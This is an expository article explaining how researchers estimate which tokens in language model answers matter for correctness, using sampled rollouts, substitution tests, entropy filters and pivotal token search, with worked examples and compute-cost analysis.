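# Estimating which tokens matter in language model outputs: sampled continuations, greedy tests and cheaper scores

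## What it means for a token to matter in a generated answer

A large language model generates text one token at a time. A token can be a word, part of a word, a digit or a symbol. The model bases each new token on the text so far, including the tokens it has already generated, so one token can change the rest of the answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the current British head of state. The model may name Queen Elizabeth if it first writes that the year is 2021, but King Charles if it writes 2024. For most tokens, the model could have chosen another word without affecting the result.

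The main methods test whether a token matters by intervening on the answer. They fix the answer up to some position, keep or change the token there, let the model continue to the end, and record whether the final answer is correct. Most of this work uses mathematics problems, which suit the method well because a program can check the final answer. However, at least two different quantities are called importance, and for the same token one can be close to zero while the other is close to its maximum.

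Some people want these estimates so they can locate errors. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, show a solution in which no continuation reaches the right answer once the model has written "owed", while "paid" in the same place makes the right answer much more likely. In most of the wrong answers they examined, the critical token differed from the one human annotators had marked as the mistake. Others want to explain how an answer takes shape. Bigelow and colleagues track how a model's likely final answer changes from token to token, and find that even a common word such as "that" or "who" can change it. Still others want to choose which tokens to train on. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, train models only on the tokens that pass a test of this sort, often fewer than 12% of the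 total.

### From next-token probabilities to success probability

We can define the terms with a small example that uses made-up numbers. We ask a model, "Maya buys 4 pens at 2 dollars each and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get?" The model answers, "The pens cost 4 × 2 = 8 dollars, so Maya gets 20 − 8 = 12 dollars back."

Before it writes each token, the model computes a score z(w) for every token w in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

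q(w) = exp(z(w)/T) / Σ exp(z(v)/T), with the sum running over all tokens v.

Suppose this gives "The" 0.7, "She" 0.2 and "Maya" 0.1 for the first word of the answer. Sampling draws one token at random in those proportions. A temperature T below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 spreads it more evenly. Many set-ups also discard the least likely tokens before the draw. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of where mathematical solutions go wrong, follows the model makers' recommendations and samples at a temperature of 0.6, 0.7 or 1.0, depending on the model family.

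In greedy decoding, the model always takes the token with the highest probability, here "The", so a given text has exactly one continuation. Sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature goes to zero.

Token entropy condenses the spread of the next-token probabilities into one number:

H = −Σ q(w) log q(w).

Entropy is zero when a single token has all the probability, and it grows as more tokens become plausible. For the first word of Maya's answer, it is about 0.80 using natural logarithms. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that entropy is a property of the position, so it has the same value whichever token the model then draws.

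The question plus the answer written so far, up to a given token, is a prefix. A rollout is a continuation that the model generates from a prefix all the way to a final answer. (Attention rollout, which *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) describes, is an unrelated technique that combines a model's internal attention weights across layers and generates no text.) The success probability of a prefix is the chance that a sampled rollout from it ends in the correct answer. Write p(t) for the success probability after the t-th token, and p(0) for its value before the answer begins. To estimate it, one generates N rollouts from the prefix and counts:

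estimate of p(t) = (rollouts that end in the correct answer) / N.

If 880 of 1,000 rollouts from the bare question give the answer 12, the estimate of p(0) is 0.88. Lin and colleagues and Ko and colleagues both use 64 rollouts per tested position. The probability depends on the model and its sampling settings as well as the prefix. A different model, or the same model at a higher temperature, can have a quite different chance of correctly finishing the same half-written solution.

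### The prefix drop and the substitution effect

Now suppose the three possible first words lead to different success probabilities. The probability is 0.95 after "The", since the model usually goes on to work out the price of the pens, and 0.85 after "Maya". It is only 0.65 after "She", because the model tends to go straight to "She gets" and guess a number.

The first way to measure what a token did is to compare the success probability on either side of it:

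prefix drop = p(t−1) − p(t).

If the model draws "She", the prefix drop is 0.88 − 0.65 = 0.23. If it draws "The", the drop is 0.88 − 0.95 = −0.07, a small rise. Ko and colleagues show a real case in which a model factorises 1,092 as 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13, writing a 7 where a 3 belongs. The estimated success probability falls sharply at that 7, and the final answer is 22 instead of 25.

The second way is to name an alternative and compare the two tokens directly. Let s(w) be the success probability after the model has written w at the position in question. Then for an original token a and an alternative b,

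substitution effect of replacing a with b = s(b) − s(a).

Replacing "She" with "The" has an effect of 0.95 − 0.65 = 0.30, and replacing it with "Maya" has an effect of 0.20. A token has one prefix drop but a separate substitution effect for each alternative, so a reported substitution effect is incomplete without the alternative used, and it should also come with a description of how the model continued. With sampled rollouts, the effect is a difference between two probabilities. Greedy decoding gives each side a single continuation, right or wrong, so the effect can only be −1, 0 or 1. Bigelow and colleagues compare the whole distribution of final answers after one token and after another, so their comparison also detects a switch from one wrong answer to another.

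A substitution effect compares the token with one specified alternative, while the prefix drop compares it with whatever the model would have written from that point, which can include the same token.

### The averaging identity and its bound

That last clause has a consequence that one can derive exactly. Go back to the 1,000 rollouts from Maya's question. About 700 of them begin with "The", and 95% of those succeed, which makes 665. About 200 begin with "She", and 130 succeed. About 100 begin with "Maya", and 85 succeed. The total is 880, the figure that gave p(0). Every rollout has to begin with some token, so the success probability before a token is the average of the success probabilities after each possible token, weighted by their probabilities:

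p(t−1) = Σ q(w) s(w).

Bigelow and colleagues use the same average in their method, but they average distributions over all final answers instead of the chance of a correct one. The identity is exact when the weights are the probabilities used to sample the next token in the rollouts, after temperature and any cut-off are applied. Estimates from a finite number of rollouts satisfy it only approximately.

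Now let a be the token in the answer, so that p(t) = s(a). Subtract s(a) from both sides. Because the weights sum to 1, it can move inside the sum, where the term for a itself vanishes:

p(t−1) − p(t) = Σ q(b) [s(b) − s(a)], with the sum over all alternatives b other than a.

The brackets are substitution effects. A token's prefix drop is thus the sum of all its substitution effects, each multiplied by the probability of the alternative. For "She" that gives 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.23, as before. No substitution effect can be larger than 1 in size, and the alternatives together have probability 1 − q(a), so

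|p(t−1) − p(t)| ≤ 1 − q(a).

A token that the model writes with probability q cannot have an absolute prefix drop greater than 1 − q.

The first 8 in Maya's answer shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose the model writes the 8 with probability 0.995, a 6 with probability 0.004 and some other digit with probability 0.001. After the 8, the success probability is 0.98. After any other digit, the model carries the wrong price into the subtraction and always fails. The identity gives a success probability before the digit of 0.995 × 0.98 = 0.9751, so the prefix drop is −0.0049, within the bound of 0.005 on its size. Yet replacing the 8 with a 6 has an effect of −0.98. Success depends almost entirely on the digit being an 8, but the model was almost certain to write an 8, so writing it barely changed the success probability.

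The same reasoning applies to errors. If a model has a 99.5% chance of writing a wrong digit at some point, and would not correct it later, its success probability is already close to zero just before that point, so writing the digit barely lowers it. Any large drop comes earlier, at the token that committed the model to the mistake. If the model was going to fail from the start, there is no such drop. Ko and colleagues observed this extreme case with a small Llama model on 30 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The estimated success probability stayed below 0.05 throughout all 30 wrong answers, and their method, which looks for drops, flagged no tokens.

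Near-certain tokens make up most of a typical answer. In the seven models that Ko and colleagues studied, between 64% and 78% of all tokens had a probability above 0.99. None of those tokens can have a true prefix drop above 0.01, so the excess in any larger estimate is due to sampling error. Wang and colleagues collected over a million tokens from Qwen3-8B and found that about half had an entropy below 0.01. At that entropy, the most likely token has a probability above 0.998, so the prefix drop is at most 0.002 when the model writes that token.

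High entropy does not guarantee a large prefix drop. If the model is evenly split between "so" and "and" in the middle of Maya's answer, and either word leaves a success probability of 0.97, the prefix drop and the substitution effect are both zero. The entropy of an even split is 0.69, which would put this position in the top fifth of Wang and colleagues' sample, where the cut-off was 0.672. A large prefix drop requires both a real chance that the model would have written something else and alternatives with different success probabilities.

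When there is a large drop, the identity implies that at least one alternative was better, because the weighted sum of the substitution effects is positive, but it doesn't identify which one. If the model sampled a different token, the greedy token is a natural candidate because it has the largest weight among the alternatives. Ko and colleagues tried this swap at 17 positions where Qwen3-8B had sampled a non-greedy token and the estimated success probability had fallen. Substituting the greedy token raised the success probability in 15 cases, left it unchanged in one and lowered it slightly in one.

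The prefix drops across a whole answer add up to the first success probability minus the last, because the probabilities in between cancel. The last probability is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Maya's correct answer started at 0.88, so its prefix drops sum to −0.12 however long it is, while those of a wrong answer to the same question would sum to 0.88. Substitution effects have no such fixed total, so every digit in a long calculation can have one close to −1.

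### Critical, pivotal, forking and cliff tokens

Researchers use four names for tokens that matter, and two of them have more than one meaning. Lin and colleagues define a critical token as the first token in a wrong answer after which the estimated success probability is zero and stays below 5%. Ruan and colleagues use the same name for a token in a correct answer whose tested substitutes all lead to a wrong one. A pivotal token raises or lowers the estimated success probability by more than a fixed amount, such as 0.2. Bigelow and colleagues define a forking token as one whose replacement substantially changes the distribution of final answers, while Wang and colleagues use the name for any token at a high-entropy position. Ko and colleagues define a cliff token as one whose estimated prefix drop exceeds a threshold adjusted for sampling noise.

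The 8 in Maya's answer shows fairly well how these definitions differ. Ruan and colleagues, who test the second and third most probable tokens with greedy continuations, would call it critical if the answer is the model's greedy one. Lin and colleagues would not consider it, because they look only at wrong answers. It is neither pivotal nor a cliff, because its true prefix drop is at most half a percentage point. Its entropy is about 0.03, far too low for a forking token in Wang and colleagues' sense. Bigelow and colleagues would probably skip it too, since they resample only from alternatives that the model was reasonably likely to write.

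## Estimating importance by sampling many continuations at each position

Studies that estimate importance from sampled continuations differ in where they cut off the answer, what they put at that position and what they count. Those choices determine whether the resulting estimate is closer to a prefix drop or to a substitution effect.

### The common procedure

1. Generate one answer and freeze it. This frozen answer is the trace. Ko and colleagues sample one per problem and keep it whether it is right or wrong. Lin and colleagues use only wrong answers, and Bigelow and colleagues use the greedy answer.
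2. Choose the positions to test. The thorough option is every token. A cheaper one is a subset, such as the positions with the highest entropy.
3. At each position, keep the token, to estimate its prefix drop, or replace it, to estimate a substitution effect.
4. Sample N rollouts from the resulting prefix, with the same temperature and other settings throughout.
5. Score the final answers as right or wrong. Some studies instead record which answer came out, or whether it matches the one in the trace.
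6. Compare the scores between neighbouring positions, or between different tokens at the same position, and apply a rule for how large a difference has to be.

*token level forking paths in reasoning traces some examples*, an informal LessWrong post, uses the version that keeps each token. The author took traces in which a Qwen3 reasoning model had answered multiple-choice questions correctly, and resampled 20 times after each token. On an anatomy question, the success rate was about 30% before the model wrote "anterior and lateral to this muscle", and about 80% afterwards. The model had given "anterior" a probability of only 14%. If the whole rise came at that word, the averaging identity gives an average success rate after the other possible words of (0.30 − 0.14 × 0.80) / 0.86, or about 22%. The author scanned traces at intervals of 100 tokens and picked the most interesting stretches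 by hand, so we can't infer from these examples how common such jumps are.

The choice of trace limits what a study can find. A greedy trace contains only the model's top choices, so it can't contain a token that hurt the answer because the model drew something unlikely. In sampled answers from the seven models that Ko and colleagues tested, 18% to 62% of cliff tokens were not the greedy choice. A study of wrong answers misses the tokens that rescued an answer.

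### The last chance in a wrong answer

In 2024, Lin and colleagues applied the procedure to every token of 200 wrong answers by Llama-3-8B, half to grade-school word problems from GSM8K and half to competition problems from MATH. They left each token in place and sampled 64 rollouts after it. They counted a token as critical if none of its own 64 rollouts succeeded and fewer than 5% (at most three of 64) succeeded after each later token.

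The second condition rules out cases where the estimated success rate is zero only temporarily. This can happen when the model later notices a mistake and recovers, or when all 64 rollouts fail by chance although the true success probability is slightly above zero.

Lin and colleagues search for critical tokens by running 64 rollouts per token, without perturbing any positions. They change a token only in a later experiment, after they have found the critical one. Ruan and colleagues describe this kind of method as "perturbing positions and running 64 rollouts per token", which gets the number right but wrongly includes perturbation in the search.

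They found a critical token in all 100 MATH answers and in 99 of the 100 GSM8K answers. The remaining answer had a token that met only the first condition. The last token of a finished wrong answer will normally meet both conditions, because the model has already stated the wrong result by then. The high rate is therefore less interesting than where the critical tokens were.

In 65% of the GSM8K answers and 87% of the MATH answers, the critical token was not the one that human annotators had marked as the mistake. It came before the error 33 times and after it 32 times in GSM8K, and before it 56 times and after it 31 times in MATH. When the critical token comes after the error, the model could still have corrected itself after making the mistake. When it comes before, the model had lost nearly all chance of success before it wrote anything an annotator would mark as wrong. This can happen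 because later arithmetic may depend on a word that involves no arithmetic itself, such as "owed" in the paper's example.

The mismatch was smallest for calculation errors, at 57% in GSM8K and 80% in MATH. For GSM8K, Lin and colleagues report a mismatch of 72.7% for answers with a missing step and 82.3% for those with a misunderstood question. Their counts of positions imply that these two figures are swapped, since they give 14 of 17 (82%) for missing steps and 16 of 22 (73%) for misunderstandings. The swap doesn't affect the totals.

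Critical tokens also came from every token class. In GSM8K, 32 of the 100 were numbers, 22 were content words, 18 were function words such as "of" or "the", 15 were punctuation and 13 were operators. In MATH, operators were the largest group, with 31, followed by numbers, with 25. Searching only numbers and operators would have missed 55% of the critical tokens in GSM8K and 44% in MATH.

Lin and colleagues then tested the effect of blocking the critical token. They kept the answer up to the position just before it, set the token's probability to zero so that the model had to sample a different one, and let the model continue. They report Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k rollouts is correct. With the critical token in place, Pass@k is zero by definition for every k they tested. Blocking it raised Pass@1 to about 30% and Pass@64 to over 90% on both sets of problems.

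Much of this improvement follows from the definition of a critical token, which comes close to guaranteeing a high Pass@64. The token just before the critical one meets the second condition, because all the tokens after it have success rates below 5%. If none of its 64 rollouts had been correct, it would have been the critical token itself, so at least one must have been correct. That rollout almost certainly continued with a token other than the critical one, because the estimated success probability after the critical token is zero. Blocking the critical token forces every rollout to use a different token there, so 64 new attempts should usually include at least one success.

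Pass@1 is more informative, because it shows how much the critical token cost. Let q be the probability of the critical token and m the success probability when the model has to write something else. If success after the critical token is zero, the averaging identity reduces to

success probability before the critical token = (1 − q) × m.

Since m averaged about 0.30, the success probability just before the critical token averaged at most about 0.30. The typical wrong answer was therefore already likely to fail before that token, either because earlier tokens had lowered its success probability or because the probability was low from the start. Suppose the success probability falls from 0.80 to 0.05 at one token, and from 0.05 to zero twenty tokens later. Lin and colleagues' definition picks out the second token, although the first caused nearly all of the drop. Ko and colleagues object to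 the definition for this reason, and look for the drop in success probability instead of the point where it reaches zero.

Blocking any token before the collapse gives the model another chance, so a comparison with ordinary tokens would also help. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) makes one using paraphrastic probing, a technique that picks candidate critical tokens from the early steps of a solution. It checks these candidates with rollouts and the 5% criterion. In each of ten runs, the researchers tested a random 40% of the candidates and did the same with randomly chosen tokens. Replacing the candidates improved accuracy significantly more than replacing the random tokens. The benefit thus depends on the choice of token, although this technique selects tokens differently from Lin and colleagues.

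Ko and colleagues ran a similar test on wrong answers from seven newer models. They cut each answer at its first cliff token and compared rollouts starting just before the token with rollouts starting just after it. In the rollouts starting before it, the model was free to write the token again. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, another set of grade-school problems, Pass@1 was 0.60 from before the token and 0.23 from after it. Pass@64 reached 1.0 in every setting when the rollouts started before the token, and ranged from 0.67 to 1.0 when they started after it. The one exception was Qwen3-4B on GSM1K, where starting after the token gave slightly higher results for 8, 16 and 32 attempts.

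This is a better test than blocking the critical token in two respects. The success rate with the token in place is not fixed at zero by definition, and the rollouts are independent of those Ko and colleagues used to find the token, so the same lucky or unlucky batch can't affect both the choice of token and its measured effect. The token's own effect is also clearer. For Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the chance of success by 37 percentage points on average, and more than a fifth of attempts still succeeded after it.

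Models also recover this way in complete answers. Of the 358 answers in which Ko and colleagues found a cliff token, 32.4% were still correct. In one, Qwen3-4B's success probability on a competition problem fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, then rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began checking its arithmetic. Neither token could be critical in Lin and colleagues' sense, because the success rate never reached zero and the answer was right. For models that often correct themselves, searching for tokens from which the model never recovers will therefore miss many harmful tokens.

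### Tracking every possible answer

In 2024, Bigelow and colleagues recorded each rollout's answer instead of scoring it as right or wrong, so their method also works when there is no correct answer, as with a story that can end in two ways.

The researchers began with a greedy answer from GPT-3.5. At every position, they listed up to ten of the most probable tokens, leaving out any with a probability below 5%. They put each listed token at that position and sampled 30 continuations. A second model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, extracted the final answer from each continuation. They repeated this for about 30 questions in each of seven tasks, including word problems, general-knowledge questions and short stories.

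Each token's outcome distribution is the share of continuations after that token that reach each final answer. Averaging these distributions with the weights from the averaging identity gives the distribution for the whole position.

When computing the shares, Bigelow and colleagues weight each continuation by the probability the model gave it, rather than counting all continuations equally. Sampling already favours likely continuations, so with only 30 samples the weighting favours them further. The probability of a long text is the product of many token probabilities and can vary enormously between texts, so a few of the 30 continuations may supply most of the weight.

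#### Change points

The first analysis looks for abrupt changes in the position's distribution as the answer grows. Bigelow and colleagues condense each distribution into one number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the answer:

y(t) = √ Σ [o(t, k) − o(0, k)]², with the sum running over all final answers k,

where o(t, k) is the share of answer k at position t. A statistical model then divides the series y into segments and fits a straight line to each. A boundary between two segments is a change point. The method is Bayesian, which here means that it gives probabilities: one for a change point at each token, and one for each possible number of change points in the whole answer. Bigelow and colleagues accept that an answer has a change point when at least one is more than nine times as probable as none.

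Using the distance from the start makes the calculation manageable, but it can hide a change. Suppose a model starts evenly split between A and B, then settles on A, and later switches completely to B. The distance from the even split is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, for both A and B, so the series jumps when the model settles on A but stays flat when it switches to B.

The share of answers with at least one change point ranged from zero in a simple task about whether a coin is still heads up to 63% in a task where the model joins the last letters of four names. It was 43% for MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, and 32% for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The two sets of mathematics problems had 30% and 27%, and the stories had 7%. *Forking Fast* (2026), a follow-up on estimates that need less computation, describes the typical pattern as long stable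 segments with sharp changes between them.

The tokens at the change points fall into different groups. Some state a fact that the rest of the answer depends on. In one HotpotQA question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model had to name an American actress born on June 19, 1972. It wrote "Mia", the start of Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967, and the distribution immediately concentrated on Mia Sara. The model later made a false statement about a film, but this no longer affected the answer.

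Other change points mark where the model writes its answer. In a physics question from MMLU, the distribution stayed uncertain until the model gave an acceleration of 9.8 m/s². The equation in the previous sentence worked out to the correct value, 8.9, but the first digit had a 54% probability of being 9 and a 29% probability of being 8. In the last-letter task, the distribution also often stayed uncertain until the final answer. Tokens like these have a large effect because they are part of the answer, and they reveal little about the reasoning.

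The most surprising cases involve tokens with no obvious connection to the result. In a GSM8K question about energy costs, one change point was an opening bracket after "weekly consumption". The most likely answer was $3,528 if the model wrote the bracket and $504 if it wrote "by" instead. The correct answer, 21, had been the most likely at the start but disappeared from the distribution along the way.

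Bigelow and colleagues also checked whether change points occur simply because the model sampled an improbable token. A token's probability was almost unrelated to the probability of a change point there. The slight correlation was positive, and many of the most probable change points fell on high-probability tokens. However, the bound on the prefix drop applies to each final answer separately, so a token with a probability of 0.95 cannot change any answer's share by more than 0.05. Where an abrupt change seems to fall on a nearly certain token, the real change may have come a token or two earlier, or the estimate may be wrong.

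#### Survival analysis

The second analysis compares the possible tokens at each position, including those the model did not choose. For each alternative, Bigelow and colleagues compute the distance between its outcome distribution and that of the original token. If the distance exceeds a threshold, usually 0.6, they count the alternative as one that would have led to substantially different outcomes. When only two answers are possible, a distance of 0.6 means that about 42 percentage points of probability shift from one answer to the other.

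The hazard h(t) is the total probability of all such alternatives at position t. The survival rate is the chance of going through the whole answer without drawing any of them:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

This is the standard definition, and it fits the falling curves that Bigelow and colleagues describe. Their printed formula is probably a slip, because it is one minus the product of the hazards, which would rise towards 1 as the answer gets longer.

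Even a small hazard at each token can lead to a low survival rate by the end of an answer. If each of 200 tokens has a 1% chance of being replaced by one that changes the outcome, the survival rate is 0.99^200, or about 0.13. The average survival rate at the end of an answer was between 0.13 and 0.33 in all seven tasks, and was lowest for MMLU and GSM8K.

The survival rate was 0.20 in the coin task, where no answer had a change point. This is possible because survival rates and change points measure different things. For example, an alternative token with a probability of 6% might move 42 percentage points of probability from one answer to the other. It would shift the position's distribution by about 2.5 points, too little to count as an abrupt change, but 27 such positions would bring the survival rate down to 0.19. Across all the questions, Bigelow and colleagues found a correlation of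 about zero between the number of change points and the final survival rate.

Change points and hazards differ in the same way as the prefix drop and the substitution effect, but they cover all answers, not just correct ones. A change point shows that the model's likely answer changed as it wrote the trace, while a hazard shows that it would have changed if the model had written something else. A trace can have many of one and none of the other, so anyone who claims that it "contains forking tokens" needs to specify which analysis found them.

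### Substituting tokens at uncertain positions

Testing every position wastes many rollouts on tokens that the model was almost certain to write. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) use entropy to choose which positions to test, then use rollouts to decide which of those tokens matter. They call the method rollout-based forking token detection.

Pang and colleagues add rollouts to exclude positions that have high entropy but don't affect the answer, which can happen when two words are interchangeable. In one of their examples, the model splits its probability between "company" and "company's", and the sentence means the same either way. Wang and colleagues' definition of a forking token could include such a position.

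They start from a greedy answer and set five parameters:

- k = 5: they test only the five positions with the highest entropy.
- m = 3: at each position, they try the three most probable tokens other than the original.
- n = 10: they sample ten continuations after each substitute.
- Temperature 0.7: this is the setting for the continuations, so the ten can differ.
- α = 0.5: a position counts as a forking token if, for at least one substitute, more than half of the continuations end in a different answer from the original. With ten continuations, that means at least six.

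The total is 5 × 3 × 10 = 150 rollouts per answer, regardless of the answer's length. A position can qualify even if only one of its three substitutes has an effect. The rule compares the new answers with the original one, regardless of whether either is correct, so a forking token may mark a place where the model could have gone wrong or one where it could have reached the right answer.

The entropy filter always selects five positions, even in an answer with no real uncertainty, and it can never find more than five forking tokens. It also skips near-certain tokens, like the 8 in Maya's answer.

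A more serious weakness is that the method has no control, because Pang and colleagues sample continuations after the substitutes but not after the original token. Suppose that at some position the model would reach the greedy answer in only 40% of sampled continuations, whichever word came next. Swapping "company" for "company's" would then produce a different answer about 60% of the time, and the position would usually qualify even though the swap had no effect on how often the model reached the greedy answer. The method therefore handles synonyms well only where most continuations already lead to the same answer. Sampling another ten continuations with the original token at each position would fix this, but would add 50 rollouts per answer.

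Pang and colleagues used the method to compare three ways of training Qwen3-8B on a financial task. The model reads two passages, each containing a number, and decides whether the numbers refer to the same fact. The first version learned from 10,000 explanations by human annotators and then from reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for correct final answers. It reached 90.3% accuracy. The second had only the reinforcement learning and reached 88.1%. The third received parts of the human explanations as hints in its prompts during training and reached 89.1%.

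In the version that first learned from the explanations, the most frequent forking tokens included "different", "not", "annual" and "operating_income". In the other two versions, they included "but", "if", "because" and "possible". Pang and colleagues conclude that the first version had learned the steps the task requires, such as comparing the dates and subjects of the two numbers, while the others relied on generic reasoning.

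The word lists are only weak evidence for that reading. They count how often each word was a forking token, and a word that appears more often has more chances to be one. A model that has learned from annotators' explanations will tend to use their vocabulary, and may write fewer sentences with "but" and "if". Words such as "different" and "not" also tend to state the verdict. In one example, the model chooses between "different" and "consistent" in its conclusion, and replacing one with the other reverses the answer, much as replacing the 9 in "9.8" did in the physics question. Tokens such as "annual", or the choice between 2024 and 2023 earlier in the same example, are better evidence because they concern the facts the model has to compare before it reaches a verdict.

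| Design | What it perturbs | Rollouts | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Nothing during the search; the follow-up experiment blocks the critical token | 64 after each token of a wrong answer | The first token after which estimated success is zero and stays below 5% |
| Bigelow and colleagues | Every token, with up to ten candidates of at least 5% probability | 30 per candidate | Distributions of final answers, change points and a survival rate |
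| Pang and colleagues | The five tokens with the highest entropy, with three substitutes each | 10 per substitute, 150 per answer | Up to five tokens with a substitute that usually changes the final answer |

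## What the sampling costs and how it has been reduced

Estimating the prefix drop of every token requires completing the answer many times from every position. A longer answer takes more computation because it has both more positions to test and more text left to generate from each one.

### Why the cost grows with the square of the length

Suppose an answer has T tokens and we sample N rollouts after each one. If the rollouts end at about the same length as the original answer, each rollout from position t adds about T − t tokens. Ko and colleagues sum these over the whole answer:

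tokens generated = N × [(T − 1) + (T − 2) + … + 1 + 0] = N × T × (T − 1) / 2 ≈ N × T² / 2.

There are N × T rollouts, and the average one is half as long as the answer.

Sampling 64 rollouts at each position of a 220-token answer requires generating about 1.5 million tokens. A 10,000-token answer, a common length for a reasoning model on a hard problem, is 45 times as long but requires about 3.2 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times as many.

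Designs that replace tokens multiply the amount of sampling again, by the number of candidates at each position. Bigelow and colleagues allow up to ten candidates with 30 continuations each, so an uncertain position can require 300 continuations. *Forking Fast*, a paper with the same first author, reports that the method often uses millions of tokens for a single answer.

### What batching and prefix caching save

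Batching means generating many rollouts at the same time. For each new token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, and one read can serve a whole batch. Rollouts suit batching because none has to wait for another. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025), a study that uses rollouts to train models, reports up to 5,000 tokens per second for a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100, a data-centre GPU. At that speed, the 220-token answer takes about five minutes and the 10,000-token answer more than seven days. Batching doesn't reduce the number of tokens, so once the GPU is fully occupied, twice as many tokens take twice as long.

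Prefix caching saves a different part of the work. A model has to process every token in a prefix before it can continue it. If each rollout did this separately, the model would process another N × T² / 2 prefix tokens. A cache stores the intermediate results, so all 64 rollouts from a position can share them. Each prefix also extends the previous one by a single token, so the model needs to process the original answer only once.

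This removes nearly all the repeated reading, but reading was already the faster part of the work, because a model can process known text in parallel but has to generate new tokens one after another. The model must still generate the N × T² / 2 new tokens, because the rollouts differ after the prefix. Each new token also attends to all the text before it, so the computation per token rises with length, and for very long answers the total grows faster than the square of the length.

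Reusing rollouts could reduce the number of new tokens. If a rollout begins with the token that comes next in the original answer, it is also a valid rollout from the next position. When that token has a probability of 0.99, about 63 of the 64 rollouts could be reused. But neighbouring estimates would then share most of their rollouts, and a statistical test that assumes independent samples would no longer apply. The formula above assumes fresh rollouts at every position.

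### A measured bill

Ko and colleagues' study of cliff tokens shows how much compute a full scan takes in practice. For each of 230 problems, they tested one trace from each of seven models, using 80 GB A100 GPUs.

| Problems | Traces | GPU-hours | GPU-hours per trace | Longest rollout allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM1K | 700 | 392 | 0.56 | 1,024 tokens |
| MATH500 | 700 | 2,087 | 2.98 | 2,048 tokens |
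| AIME 2025 | 210 | 1,568 | 7.47 | 4,096 tokens |
| Total | 1,610 | 4,047 | 2.51 | |

The rollouts ran on eight GPUs at a time, so the total corresponds to about three weeks of continuous running. The AIME traces made up 13% of the sample but took 39% of the GPU time. Each took about 13 times as long as a GSM1K trace, which is the ratio the formula gives for answers about 3.7 times as long.

These cases also required fairly little compute, because the largest models had 8 billion parameters and the Qwen3 models ran with their long reasoning mode switched off. Even so, compute limited Ko and colleagues to 100 problems from each of GSM1K and MATH500.

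The limits on rollout length reduced the compute needed, but they can affect the estimates. An AIME trace could run to 8,192 tokens, while a rollout had to finish within 4,096. A rollout that starts early in a long trace may reach that limit before it produces an answer. The estimated success probability can therefore start too low and rise later only because less of the solution remains.

### Stopping early and skipping positions

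Ko and colleagues also stop scanning a trace once the estimated success probability has been zero for 20 consecutive tokens. If a 2,000-token trace has no chance of success from the start, this rule avoids generating about 98% of the rollout tokens. If the trace fails halfway through, the rule saves only about a quarter, because rollouts from the second half are shorter. It usually saves nothing on correct traces.

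If all 64 rollouts fail at each of 20 positions, that makes 1,280 failures in a row. Such a run would occur about three times in a million if the true success probability stayed at 1%, and 28% of the time if it stayed at 0.1%. The rule will therefore sometimes abandon a trace that still has a small chance of success.

That should rarely lose a cliff token. Under their threshold, a drop can count only if the estimated success probability was at least 18% beforehand. The averaging identity implies that the true success probability stays the same on average as the model samples tokens, so a trace with a true success probability of 0.1% has at most a 1 in 180 chance of ever returning to 18%.

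Testing only every fourth token, or every thirty-second, reduces the sampling more drastically, by a factor of about 4 or 32. Ko and colleagues tried this on their own data by cutting each trace into equal chunks and flagging a chunk if the success rate fell by more than their threshold from its start to its end. They compared the flagged chunks with the 709 cliff tokens from the full scan.

Chunks of 4 tokens recovered only 40.7% of the cliff tokens, chunks of 8 recovered 37.9%, chunks of 16 recovered 35.9% and chunks of 32 recovered 34.5%. Between 60% and 62% of the flagged chunks contained a cliff token.

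Ko and colleagues attribute the misses to success probabilities that fall and then recover within a chunk, leaving similar values at its start and end. Several small declines can also add up to a large one, causing a chunk to be flagged when it contains no cliff token.

Sampling noise probably accounts for part of the low recall too. The full scan's labels are noisy, and it scores 100% only because Ko and colleagues compare it with itself. Suppose a token truly lowers the success probability from 0.6 to 0.4. The measured drop must reach about 0.24 for the token to be flagged, so a scan flags it only about 31% of the time, when chance exaggerates the drop. A second full scan with new rollouts would therefore miss it more than two-thirds of the time. Chunks mostly rely on rollouts from positions other than the two that produced the label, so they usually don't reproduce the exaggerated drop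 either.

The small difference between chunks of 4 and 32 tokens is consistent with this. If recoveries were the main problem, longer chunks should do much worse, because they leave more room for a recovery. This evidence is weak, though, because longer chunks also get more hits by accumulating small declines. Repeating the full scan with fresh rollouts would show how much of the loss comes from skipping positions.

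### Searching a trace by splitting it

A fixed grid spends the same effort on every part of an answer. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, describe a method that concentrates on the parts where success changes. They developed it to train phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, and call it pivotal token search. In simplified form, with p for the estimated success probability, it works like this:

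```
search(prefix, segment):
    if |p(prefix + segment) − p(prefix)| < gap:
        stop
    if segment is a single token:
        record it as pivotal and stop
    split segment into left and right
    search(prefix, left)
    search(prefix + left, right)
```

The search begins with the whole answer as one segment. It drops any segment where success changes by less than the gap from start to end, and keeps splitting the others until it reaches single tokens. Storing each estimate avoids sampling the same position twice.

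Suppose a 220-token answer has one pivotal token near the middle, and the chance of success changes only there. A search that repeatedly halves the segment containing that token needs estimates at the start and at eight midpoints. With 64 rollouts at each, it generates about 70,000 tokens, compared with 1.5 million for the same number of rollouts at every token. For a 10,000-token answer, the totals are about 5 million and 3.2 billion. The saving grows with length because doubling the answer adds only one more split. However, each additional pivotal token requires its own series of splits.

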